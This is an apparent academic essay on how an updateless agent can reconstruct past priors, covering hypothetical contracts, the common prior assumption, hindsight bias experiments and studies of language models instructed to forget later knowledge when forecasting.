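Greaves may be right that nothing fixed the meaning of "well-being" in advance. That defends Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarian", but Ann still has to decide whether her own and Ben's attitudes to risk should affect how much she gives him. Greaves also accepts the related criticism that the theorems support at most a weighted sum of people's well-being.

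The objection doesn't affect an agent that only wants to judge policies by its own goals. Such an agent needs numbers that represent its preferences over gambles, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are such numbers.

### Agreements that nobody made

Before the contest, Ann would have agreed that the winner should share. In *The Original Position*, Dworkin denies that what someone would have agreed to is enough to bind them. A hypothetical contract, he writes, "is no contract at all". Suppose someone who doesn't know what her painting is worth would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday she learns that it is valuable. It wouldn't be fair for a court to make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because she would have agreed to on Monday.

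Dworkin also describes a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player might naturally reply that the second would have agreed to abandon such hands if asked beforehand. Dworkin thinks this imagined agreement adds nothing to the real argument, which is that abandoning the hand is fair and sensible.

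He allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may ask whether the man would consent to a transfusion. The answer shows what the man wants in the circumstances in which the doctor acts, but Ann's earlier willingness to share doesn't show what she wants now that she has won.

Dworkin distinguishes antecedent interest from actual interest, which answers a reply one could make, that sharing was in Ann's interest before the contest even if she never agreed to it. It may be in someone's interest to bet on a horse at certain odds before the race, but not at the same odds after the horse has stumbled on the first turn. A policy's ex ante value measures antecedent interest. The sharing policy was worth +10 to Ann before the contest, but now that she has won, giving is worth −40 to her.

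A late adopter can point out that Dworkin is discussing what others may fairly force on a person, while it is deciding its own actions. Ann may choose to share whether or not a court could make her. This limits Dworkin's objection but doesn't give Ann a reason to share. Cohesive decision theory, which requires no earlier commitment, would give her one if her policy would have affected how Ben treated her. But her reason would then come from that theory, and the hypothetical agreement would again add nothing.

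Rawls has a different answer, which Dworkin quotes. The agreement never took place, but we do accept its conditions, or could come to accept them after reflection. The veil is then a way of working out what those conditions imply. Dworkin finds it persuasive and looks for the deeper principles that make it so.

This answer suits a late adopter that wants to be impartial. If Ann already thinks the accident of winning shouldn't determine who gets the land, the veil can help her work out how much to share. It can't help in the same way if she cares only about her own trees, because she doesn't hold the convictions Rawls appeals to.

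## Whether all agents should reconstruct the same prior

Two late adopters that meet Omega separately can judge their policies by different priors without interfering with each other. But if they want to keep a bargain they would have made, they need to know what it was worth to each of them beforehand, and they may reconstruct different answers. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that everyone started with the same prior. If rationality requires a common prior, all late adopters should reconstruct the same one.

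### The common prior assumption

In a game of incomplete information, the players lack some relevant knowledge about one another, such as what the others want or believe. In the late 1960s, Harsanyi proposed modeling such games by treating the players as if they had once shared a single prior and had then each conditionalized on private information. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) describes this as the claim that people's opinions differ only because their information differs. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), then those posteriors are equal.

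A shared prior also gives an ex ante bargain a definite total value. Under the policy discussed earlier, the winner of Ann and Ben's contest for land gives up 40 units of utility so that the loser gains 60. If Ann has credence a that she will win, and Ben has credence b that Ann will win, the policy is worth 60 − 100a to Ann and 100b − 40 to Ben.

| Ann's credence that she will win | Ben's credence that Ann will win | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
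|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +10 | +10 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | +5 | +5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | +30 | +30 |

When a and b are equal, the two values always add up to 20, and both people gain if the shared credence is between 0.4 and 0.6. When a and b differ, the total can be anything from −80 to 120. If each person's credence in winning is above 0.6, as in the third row, neither wants the policy.

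Once Ann has won, a late adopter has to know a and b to work out whether Ann and Ben would have agreed to share. Aumann's theorem can't supply these values, because it derives shared posteriors from shared priors. Ann and Ben now agree that Ann won, but that is consistent with every row of the table.

There is also evidence that real people don't have common priors. If they did, people with different information shouldn't trade assets merely because they disagree about their value, since each would learn something from the other's willingness to trade. People often make such trades. But *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* lists other possible explanations, such as risk aversion and errors in passing on information, so the trades don't prove that priors differ.

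### Why economists assume it

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their probabilities. Most economists use Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, which derives both separately for each decision maker. According to Hédoin, Morris finds that most justifications for assuming a common prior are pragmatic.

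One argument for common priors comes from an economist, quoted by Hellman, who complains that different priors leave enough freedom to generate "virtually any outcome". Late adopters have the same problem, because an agent that may reconstruct any prior can justify either paying Omega or refusing. But this argument only gives an economist a reason to restrict a model, not Ann a reason to believe that she and Ben once had the same credences.

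Another justification is that economists can represent apparent differences in priors as errors in processing information, or as differences in utility. A late adopter that finds an error in its reconstruction should correct it, but some differences don't come from errors. For example, two people who learn that there are two kinds of liberal can reasonably disagree about what probability they should have given to Jan being a liberal.

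The remaining justification is that rational agents with the same information have no basis for disagreement. Harsanyi held this view, which amounts to saying that there is one objective ur-prior for everyone. He suggested finding the rational prior by criteria such as simplicity and indifference. Ann and Ben could accept this and still reach different priors, because applying either criterion requires choosing a language or a way to divide up the possibilities.

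### A prior stage that never took place

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objects that the common prior assumption has no clear meaning in many of the situations to which economists apply it. Hédoin explains that Gul considers two interpretations. On the first, the players held their priors at some earlier time, but nothing guarantees that the priors were the same or that everyone knew them. On the second, there was no earlier time, and the prior is just notation for the players' beliefs about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on.

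A late adopter that remembers its old credences fits the first interpretation. It actually held that prior, though Ben may have held a different one. A late adopter that has always known how the coin landed fits the second, since it never had the credences it is trying to reconstruct.

Gul's objection affects a late adopter differently from an ordinary player. Hédoin quotes Brandenburger and Dekel's remark that "it is the conditionals, and not the priors, that are of decision-theoretic significance". This is true of an updateful player, but two updateless agents with identical present beliefs may do different things because their priors differ. The late adopter's behaviour therefore depends on a fictional prior stage, but there are no past beliefs against which to check the agent's reconstruction of it.

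Aumann's reply, as Hédoin reports it, is that the prior stage can be hypothetical. Axiomatic arguments often rely on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". He gives a model with two axioms:

1. Players with the same information have the same credences.
2. Players conditionalize when they receive new information.

He proves that players who satisfy both have a common prior. Hédoin objects that the proof will convince only people who already accept the common prior assumption, because the first axiom is an informal statement of it. Hédoin also points out that people with the same information about a sports match often bet against each other.

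The reply partly helps a late adopter. Ann can reason from a standpoint that nobody ever occupied, as Aumann does, and her reasoning isn't incoherent just because the standpoint is fictional. But the reply doesn't show that Ben's credences would have matched hers at that standpoint, because the first axiom assumes it.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, look for a meaning that doesn't involve a prior stage at all. They use an example of Gul's, in which one person knows whether it is raining and the other doesn't. Let these be Ann and Ben. Ben's credence in rain is either 0.4 or 0.5, and Ann thinks the two are equally likely. All this is common knowledge. Now consider a ticket with these payoffs:

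| | Ben's credence in rain is 0.4 | Ben's credence in rain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | $0 | $22 |
| It isn't raining | $20 | $2 |

Ann values the ticket at $11 whether or not it is raining. Ben values it at $12 whichever credence he has. Both know this, so both would willingly trade the ticket for $11.50, and no common prior could have led to their beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring prove that two people have no public disagreement of this kind exactly when their beliefs satisfy a weak version of the common prior assumption.

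This gives late adopters a test they can apply to their present beliefs, but they need to recover what they used to think, and the test can't do that for questions they now agree on. It shows only whether their remaining disagreements could have come from different information. If Ann and Ben both know that Omega's coin landed tails, and both know that they know it, they have no public disagreement about the coin. One common prior that fits their beliefs gives tails a credence of 1, and by that prior neither should pay.

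In practice the test may not rule out much either. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considers models with finitely many possibilities in which the players' priors give positive credence to the same ones. He proves that for any finite level, some model with a common prior gives the players exactly the same beliefs about the world, beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to that level. So Ann and Ben could compare opinions for as long as they liked and still not show that they lacked a common prior. The disagreement about the ticket depends on common knowledge, which involves infinitely many levels.

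### Hanson's pre-rationality condition

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors by asking where an agent's prior came from. He imagines that each agent has a pre-prior, a wider set of credences that also covers which priors nature might assign to it and to others. His pre-rationality condition is

q(E given p) = pᵢ(E)

An agent's own prior, pᵢ, must be what it would get by conditionalizing its pre-prior, q, on the fact that nature assigned the agents the full list of priors p. Hanson doesn't assume that different agents have the same pre-prior.

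Suppose that, before Ann and Ben were born, a fair lottery decided which of them would be an optimist and which a pessimist, and Ann became the optimist. Omega later flips a coin of unknown bias. Ann's prior credence in heads is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks each of them for $100. It had been ready to pay each of them $120 if the coin landed heads. By their own priors, the policy of paying was worth $76 to Ann and −$56 to Ben.

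Ann believes that the lottery had nothing to do with Omega's coin. Her pre-prior must then give heads the same credence, x, whether she became an optimist or a pessimist. But pre-rationality requires x to be 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, which is impossible. She can satisfy the condition and keep both numbers only with a pre-prior like this one:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is the optimist, Ben the pessimist | 0.4 | 0.1 |
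| Ann is the pessimist, Ben the optimist | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The first row gives heads a credence of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, as required. But the table also implies that if the coin was going to land heads, Ann was four times as likely as Ben to become the optimist. Ben needs the same table with the names exchanged, so he has to believe that in that case he was four times as likely as Ann to become the optimist, which means they disagree about how the lottery worked.

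In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only where a smaller universe was more likely, and that the other's prior doesn't independently track the truth. Nothing in genetics supports such a belief, since siblings inherit their genes by the same random process. There is also little reason to think that some children are better than others at picking up the most accurate attitudes from their culture. Hanson concludes that agents who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors.

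People learn about genetics long after they acquire their priors, so Hanson conditions both sides of the equation on background information. For a late adopter, this information can include how temperaments arise but must leave out how the coin landed. Otherwise heads has a credence of 0 on both sides, and the optimist and the pessimist pass the test without changing anything.

### What the condition leaves open

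Pre-rationality doesn't determine x. Ann could settle on 0.6 and Ben on 0.4, each regardless of temperament. Both would satisfy the condition, but paying would be worth $32 by Ann's prior and −$12 by Ben's. Hanson's argument would apply again if they agreed that a second irrelevant lottery had produced these numbers, but not if they disagreed about where the numbers came from. The title of Hanson's later post about his argument, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, omits this qualification.

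The condition doesn't require taking the average of 0.8 and 0.2. If the lottery had assigned 0.8 and 0.4, the average would have been 0.6 instead of 0.5, even though the coin would have been the same. The lottery is unrelated to the coin, so averaging the numbers it assigns doesn't produce information about the coin.

The condition also doesn't specify what to change when an agent violates it. Ann could give up her credence of 0.8, or she could decide that her temperament was a sign of how the coin would land. The second option is absurd, but only because of what she believes about lotteries and coins. The post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the condition as treating the details of one's creation like an update, and calls the argument interesting but not clearly right.

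Critics can reply that every justification has to stop somewhere. Ann can't step outside all her priors to check them, so learning that an arbitrary process produced her prior doesn't by itself oblige her to abandon it. Hanson gives an opposing example, in which someone learns that her conviction that fleas sing came from an experiment on her brain. It would seem irrational for her to keep it. But she could still rely on her other beliefs about insects, whereas an agent that distrusted its entire prior would have nothing left to correct it with.

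This suggests a limited use for Hanson's condition. A late adopter can ask whether it would have reconstructed a different prior if its temperament had been different but everything relevant to the coin had stayed the same. If so, it has a reason to remove the effect of its temperament, provided it has other grounds for choosing a credence.

### What agents can demand of each other

Rationality does require some agreement. If Ann and Ben both know that a coin was fair, and set aside what they know about how it landed, the Principal Principle requires both to give heads a credence of 1/2. If they trace a difference between their priors to a lottery that both regard as irrelevant, they can't both keep their priors and remain pre-rational. Neither requirement determines how likely they were to meet No-mega, or how strong a competitor Ben was.

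The case for consistency is stronger within one agent. Bonanno and Nehring apply their analysis to a single person at different dates, treating her earlier and later selves like different players. If she never forgets anything, a common prior across the dates amounts to conditionalization. They note that few people have challenged conditionalization in this setting. So Ann's past credences may constrain her current ones, but it doesn't follow that Ben's do.

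Agents can also agree by convention. Hédoin argues that even if Ann knows the right criteria for setting priors about social events, she should use them only if she expects others to use them too, because those events depend on what everyone believes. In the contest for land, Ann might use indifference to set her chance of winning at 1/2, and share after winning because she thinks Ben would have done the same. If Ben would have kept the land because he had always expected to win, her policy was worth −20 to her, not +10. Hédoin quotes Herbert Gintis's view that common priors are a product of common culture. This could explain why neighbours reconstruct similar priors, but it gives a stranger no reason to adopt theirs.

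Where rationality and convention don't settle which prior to use, agents have to negotiate, and this is much easier before they know the outcome. Ann and Ben don't need the same prior, because both will accept the sharing policy as long as Ann's credence that she will win is below 0.6 and Ben's is above 0.4. Or they could agree on a single credence to use for all future contests, while neither knows who will win.

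After Ann has won, negotiating over the prior is the same as negotiating over the land, because any credence above 0.6 lets her keep it. Accepting a lower credence gains her nothing from the old contest. She might still accept one because she wants to treat Ben as she would have promised to. But if she doesn't already want that, Ben can't show that she is irrational just by pointing out that his reconstructed prior differs from hers.

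## Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge

After winning the land, Ann has to judge how likely she and Ben had each thought her victory was. People are bad at this kind of judgement. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overstate how likely an outcome looked beforehand, once it is known. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what a less informed person would think. Both pull a reconstructed prior towards what happened, even when the person has nothing to gain from the error.

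### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence stating that a particular outcome had happened, which was false for three of them. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. For one sample of students, the average estimates for the war were:

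| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In all 24, students who had read that the outcome happened gave a higher estimate, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome they read also affected which details they thought mattered. One detail was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated its importance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurka victory rated it at 4.11.

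These shifts don't prove that anyone made a mistake, because an outcome can be evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, one should raise one's estimate of the share of blue balls. But the right credence before the fifth draw was still 50%, and a late adopter going back to that point should use that number.

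In his second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students the same accounts, each with a reported outcome, and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their probability estimates for the reported outcome were still an average of 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known it. The increase was 10.8 points in his first experiment, and the small difference between the two results could easily have been due to chance.

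In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Ann can therefore expect to misjudge Ben's old credence about as badly as her own.

*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the study and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people. One of the failures was a preregistered replication by Seda and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the original has low replicability. The sizes of Fischhoff's effects are therefore uncertain, but *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) cites other studies that found the bias in surgeons, physicians, nurses and voters.

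### A weight on the known outcome

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measure the error with a weight w. When an informed person estimates what an uninformed person would forecast,

estimate = w × informed forecast + (1 − w) × uninformed forecast

If w is 0, the informed person sets her extra knowledge aside completely. If w is 1, she assumes that everyone knows what she knows.

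Suppose an agent knows that Omega's fair coin landed tails. Its informed credence in heads is 0, and its uninformed credence was 1/2, so it reconstructs a credence in heads of 0.5 × (1 − w).

| Weight w | Reconstructed credence in heads | Value of paying, $120 prize | Value of paying, $10,000 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +$10.00 | +$4,950.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.475 | +$4.50 | +$4,697.50 |
| 0.12 | 0.44 | −$3.20 | +$4,344.00 |
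| 0.30 | 0.35 | −$23.00 | +$3,435.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | −$98.90 | −$49.50 |

With the $120 prize, the agent refuses once w passes 1/11 (about 0.09), but with the $10,000 prize it refuses only if w is above about 0.98.

Fischhoff's second experiment gives an idea of how large w might be. If one divides each group's shift by the largest possible shift, the 16 results average about 0.12, and 12 of them exceed 1/11. A late adopter with as much hindsight bias as these students would therefore refuse when the prize was $120 and pay when it was $10,000. But the results range from about −0.04 to 0.30, and each is an average over a small group.

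The outcomes in Fischhoff's study seemed less likely beforehand than an even chance, so the result for a coin also depends on how one extends his findings. He calculated that in the first experiment, reporting an outcome multiplied its odds by 1.96 on average. If the same happened with Omega's coin, the credence in tails would rise from 0.5 to about 0.66, as if w were 0.32. The agent would make the same two choices, but the one with the $120 prize would no longer be close.

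An agent that knows the coin was fair can apply the Principal Principle and set its prior to 1/2 instead of relying on its impressions. Fischhoff deliberately used events his students wouldn't recognize, and he notes that there is no unequivocal way to assign probabilities to such unique events. Hindsight is a greater danger to a late adopter when it has to estimate something similar, such as how common No-megas are.

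Hindsight bias can also have a large effect on a small probability. In the game of Chicken, suppose Alice would have given a crazy opponent a credence of 0.05 if she had thought of one in advance. She sees her opponent hold course and becomes certain that he is crazy. If she gives this certainty a weight w of 0.12, she reconstructs a prior of 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.05, or about 0.16. Holding course was the better policy under her true prior, but swerving is better when the prior is above 0.1.

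In counterfactual mugging, hindsight bias always favours refusing, because Omega asks for money only if the coin lands tails. Omega also won't pay the $120 on heads if it foresees that the bias would make the agent refuse on tails. The agent then loses a policy that was worth $10 in expectation before the flip, even if it sincerely intends to judge policies by its earlier credences.

### Remembered predictions

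An agent that once had an opinion might try to remember it instead of reconstructing it. Fischhoff and Beyth tested how well this works. In 1972, they asked students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China and fifteen of his visit to the Soviet Union. One was that he would meet Mao at least once. After the visits, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to reproduce their original estimates. Students who couldn't remember an estimate were asked to give the one they would have made just before the trip.

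About three quarters of the students tended to give higher numbers than before to events that they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were about two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. For events that they believed hadn't happened, only 57% tended to give lower numbers, a result that could have been due to chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may pay less attention to reports that something didn't occur.

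The researchers also fitted lines to the typical remembered probabilities. If x is the original probability in percent, the remembered one was about 54 + 0.37x for events the students believed had happened and 7 + 0.63x for the others. They would therefore typically remember a probability of 50% as about 73% if they believed the event had happened and 39% if they didn't. An agent that remembered its credence in heads as 0.39 would refuse to pay Omega when the prize was $120. These lines describe typical answers to questions about politics, so they can't predict how well a particular agent will remember its credence about a coin.

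Students couldn't easily have discovered the bias by looking back. They had often been surprised. By their own account of what happened, 16% of the events they had originally given a 5% chance took place. But very few of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had occurred. Someone who relied on such memories would conclude that she had expected most of what happened.

An agent with a dated record of its credences should therefore trust the record over its memory. The record helps only with questions the agent thought to write down. But an agent that expects to become updateless has a reason to start keeping records now.

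### Informed traders

Fischhoff's students gained nothing by answering accurately, and an economist might expect people to do better when money is at stake. Camerer and colleagues tested this with forecasts of company earnings. They gave 51 business students financial reports on eight companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings per share, paying $1 for every prediction within 10% of the actual figure. Two months later, other students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. These informed students traded assets that paid a dividend equal to the uninformed group's average prediction. To price an asset correctly, a trader had to ignore the actual earnings and estimate what the uninformed group had predicted.

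Suppose the uninformed group predicted earnings of $2 and the company earned $3. A trader who priced the asset at $2.40 would have a w of 0.4. In the experiment, prices generally settled between the uninformed prediction and the actual earnings, and the researchers could reject both w = 0 and w = 1.

They also asked 32 informed students outside the market to guess the uninformed group's predictions, and paid them $1 for each guess within 10%. These students were biased despite the reward, and telling 13 of them the correct answer after each guess made no difference. The traders' own estimates showed about half as much bias.

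To check that knowing the actual earnings caused the error, Camerer and colleagues had two more groups guess the predictions without seeing those earnings. Their guesses scattered randomly around the right answer.

The market helped partly because less biased traders made or accepted slightly more than their share of offers, so their judgments had more influence on prices. The traders could also rank themselves against each other fairly well, although the researchers asked them to do so only after trading ended.

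If trading halved a w of 0.12, the reconstructed credence in heads would rise from 0.44 to 0.47, and paying would again be the better policy with the $120 prize. But a market like this one needs a dividend to keep prices accurate. The researchers could pay one because they had collected the uninformed predictions in advance. A late adopter has to reconstruct its prior because it has no such record, so traders could bet on the prior's value only if someone else could determine it.

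### Judging precautions after an accident

A jury in an American negligence case also has to ignore the outcome and decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, given what the defendant knew before the accident. Under a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

Kamin and Rachlinski gave 76 students a case about a drawbridge. A city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. By Hand's rule, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a flood is above 10% a year. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and advised the city on whether to hire. Another group heard the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. A third group heard the same trial,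 but the judge warned them about hindsight and told them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

| Group | Said that the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| Planning meeting | 24% |
| Trial | 57.7% |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 56.0% |

Most of the students who judged the city after the flood found it negligent for a decision that three quarters of the planning group would have made. They also estimated a higher chance of a flood than the planning group did. Some of the difference may come from the setting, since a trial, unlike a planning meeting, encourages people to assign blame.

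The students' probability estimates may not have determined their verdicts. Among those who favoured hiring an operator, the average estimate was about 16% at the meeting and 18% at the trials. Among those who opposed it, the average was about 7% in both. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that students could have first decided whether the risk was above or below 10% and then chosen a number. A late adopter also knows the probability at which its choice changes, so it too may decide first and reconstruct its prior afterwards.

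### Possible causes

Fischhoff calls the effect "creeping determinism", because a reported outcome comes to seem to have been relatively inevitable. One of his proposed explanations is that people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know about the situation. This changes their memory of the situation by making some details seem important and others irrelevant. It would explain why students who thought different sides had won disagreed about the British officers' caution.

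Another explanation is that people who know how a story ended reason backwards from the ending. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the wrong turns someone could have taken from the entrance.

People may also anchor on the known answer. They start by giving the outcome a probability of 100%, look for reasons to lower it, and stop too soon. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a similar process in memory, in which people start from their present estimate and don't move far enough towards the old one.

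The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is anchoring, an agent can start from a different estimate, such as how often similar wars have ended in a British victory. This works less well if the outcome has changed what the agent remembers, because the agent may now judge different wars to be similar. Fischhoff thinks that combining the outcome with other knowledge best explains why people underestimate the bias. People do this so naturally that they may not notice the outcome has affected them.

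### Ways to reduce the bias

Kamin and Rachlinski report that most attempts to remove hindsight bias have failed, including telling people about it, urging them to try harder, making the task more relevant to them and rewarding accurate answers. Asking people to consider other possible outcomes has worked better, but it only reduces the bias. In the successful studies, participants had to write down reasons why something else might have happened, or list facts supporting each possibility. The judge in the drawbridge case only asked people to imagine alternatives. A late adopter should therefore write out its reasons for expecting the outcome that didn't occur before it settles on a number.

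An agent that knew its own w could correct for it. For Omega's coin, it would divide its reconstructed credence in heads by 1 − w. With a w of 0.12, this corrects 0.44 to 0.5. But if the agent assumes a w of 0.12 when the true value is 0.30, it reconstructs 0.35, corrects this to about 0.40, and still refuses when the prize is $120. If its true w is 0, the same correction raises an accurate 0.5 to about 0.57.

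The agent could also ask somebody who doesn't know the outcome, since people who hadn't seen the earnings could guess the uninformed predictions without bias. The agent would have to describe the situation without revealing the outcome, which is hard because hindsight affects which details seem worth mentioning. The answer would also be the other person's credence, which might differ from what the agent would have thought.

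### Telling a language model to forget

Researchers who study forecasting by language models have tried an artificial version of Fischhoff's second experiment. They want to test models on past events, but the models may have learned the answers in training, so they tell a model to answer as if its knowledge ended before the event. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which tells the model to assume it never learned anything later, even if the facts now seem obvious.

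*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether prompts can make models answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. On direct questions about facts that had changed after the pretended cutoff, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. The success rate was about 70% for words that had acquired new meanings, but only about 19.2% when the later event was a hidden cause of the answer. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should answer that Tokyo will hold the Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after the cutoff. The models often avoided stating a later fact but still gave answers that relied on its consequences.

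*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared instructed ignorance with real ignorance. The researchers gave nine models more than 400 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest resolved after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

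The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the models' performance on the two sets. This share varied by subject, from 91% for business questions to 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder for a model to suppress.

The later questions might have been harder. To check this, the researchers compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, although they did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. If DeepSeek-V3.2 would have scored 0.204 without its extra knowledge, and it gave the known outcome the same weight w on every question, its Brier score would shrink by a factor of (1 − w)², so w is about 0.18. This is a rough estimate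 from one pair of models, but a w of that size would change the choice about the $120 prize.

Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference once they had the cutoff instruction. More than 98% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events, but their forecasts still benefited from knowing the answers. So even if an agent's reasoning never mentions an outcome, that doesn't show the agent has set the outcome aside.

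The two studies disagree about reasoning models. Li and colleagues found a larger remaining gap in these models than in others, 0.086 against 0.064 when they answered directly. In the earlier study, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, reasoning models did much better than others on questions with a hidden cause. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time, and GPT-4o less than 21%. The tasks may explain the difference. The earlier study offered a choice between two answers, so a model could work out which one belonged to the pretended date. A probability forecast has no such answer to find, and even a small influence from the outcome improves the score.

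Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025 and relied on prompts, so they don't rule out other ways of removing knowledge. If a developer has kept a version of the model from before it learned the outcome, they can avoid the problem by getting the forecast from that version. Like a prediction that a person wrote down beforehand, this forecast would be made without knowing the outcome.

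## How an agent can choose a prior that favours itself

Hindsight bias can make Ann misjudge the credence she had before the contest for the land. But even an agent without this bias can, when several credences are defensible, settle on the one that lets it do what it now wants, possibly without noticing.

Error and choice can also combine. Suppose Ann's credence that she would win was 0.5. If she gives the known result a weight of 0.12, the average in Fischhoff's second experiment, she reconstructs 0.56. If she starts from 0.55, which may be just as easy to defend, the same error gives her about 0.604. The sharing policy benefited her only if her chance of winning was below 0.6, so she keeps the land, which she would not have done with the choice or the error alone.

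Hindsight and self-interest both push Ann's estimate up, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible if the estimate is too high. Ben's estimate is more informative because hindsight also raises his estimate of Ann's chance, but he gains if the figure stays below 0.6. If his estimate is too low, self-interest is the more likely cause.

### Policies that some prior can justify

One policy strictly dominates another if it does better in every possible state. A mixture, which picks among several policies by lot, can strictly dominate a policy even when none of its components does. Suppose Ann and Ben could also have agreed that the winner would share half as much land, with each of them paying a surveyor 5 units. These are Ann's gains and losses:

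| Policy | If Ann wins | If Ann loses |
|---|---|---|
| The winner shares | −40 | +60 |
| The winner keeps everything | 0 | 0 |
| The winner shares half as much, and both pay a surveyor | −25 | +25 |
| A coin toss decides between the first two | −20 | +30 |

The surveyor policy beats sharing if Ann wins and beats keeping if she loses, so neither dominates it. But the coin toss does better than the surveyor policy in both cases.

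According to a standard result in decision theory, a policy is best under some prior exactly when no other policy or mixture of policies strictly dominates it. This requires that there are finitely many policies and states, and that the choice of policy doesn't affect how likely the states are. To prove one direction, suppose a mixture does better than the policy in every state. Then the mixture does better on average under any prior, and so does at least one of the policies in it, so the original policy isn't best under any prior.

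The other half is geometric:

1. Plot each policy as a point, with one coordinate for its payoff in each state. The mixtures fill in the space between the points.
2. If no mixture beats a given policy in every state, a flat surface through that policy's point separates the mixtures from all the points that would beat it in every state. With two states, this surface is a line.
3. The slope of the surface gives a weight for each state. None of the weights is negative, and after rescaling they add up to 1, so they form a prior. No policy does better under that prior than the given one.

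Sharing and keeping both pass the test, so Ann can find a prior that justifies either one. The surveyor policy is the only one in the table that she can't justify. An agent that may pick any prior can therefore defend any policy that isn't plainly wasteful.

### Priors that fit the present posterior

A late adopter's prior should at least lead to its present credences once it takes its evidence into account. Many priors do, as the earlier formula for candidate priors shows. This requirement excludes a few more policies, such as sharing and also burning one unit's worth of trees after winning. That policy is worth −41 to Ann if she wins and 60 if she loses, so it ties with sharing under a prior that gives her no chance of winning. But that prior can't lead to her present credences, because she now knows that she won. Under any prior that can, sharing without burning is better.

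A version of the result holds for priors that yield the agent's present credences when updated on the evidence. We can treat all the possibilities compatible with the evidence as a single state and value policies there by the agent's present credences. A policy is then best under some such prior unless another policy, or a mixture of policies, does better by those credences and at least as well in every possibility the agent has ruled out.

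The policy that looks best now always passes, because nothing does better by the agent's present credences. So the requirement can never stop an agent from justifying what it currently wants to do. It only needs to have been confident enough of its evidence in advance. Let g be the amount by which its preferred policy beats the alternative by its present credences, and d the amount by which the alternative would have been better had the evidence been false. The preferred policy is the better one if the agent's prior credence in the evidence was at least

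d / (g + d)

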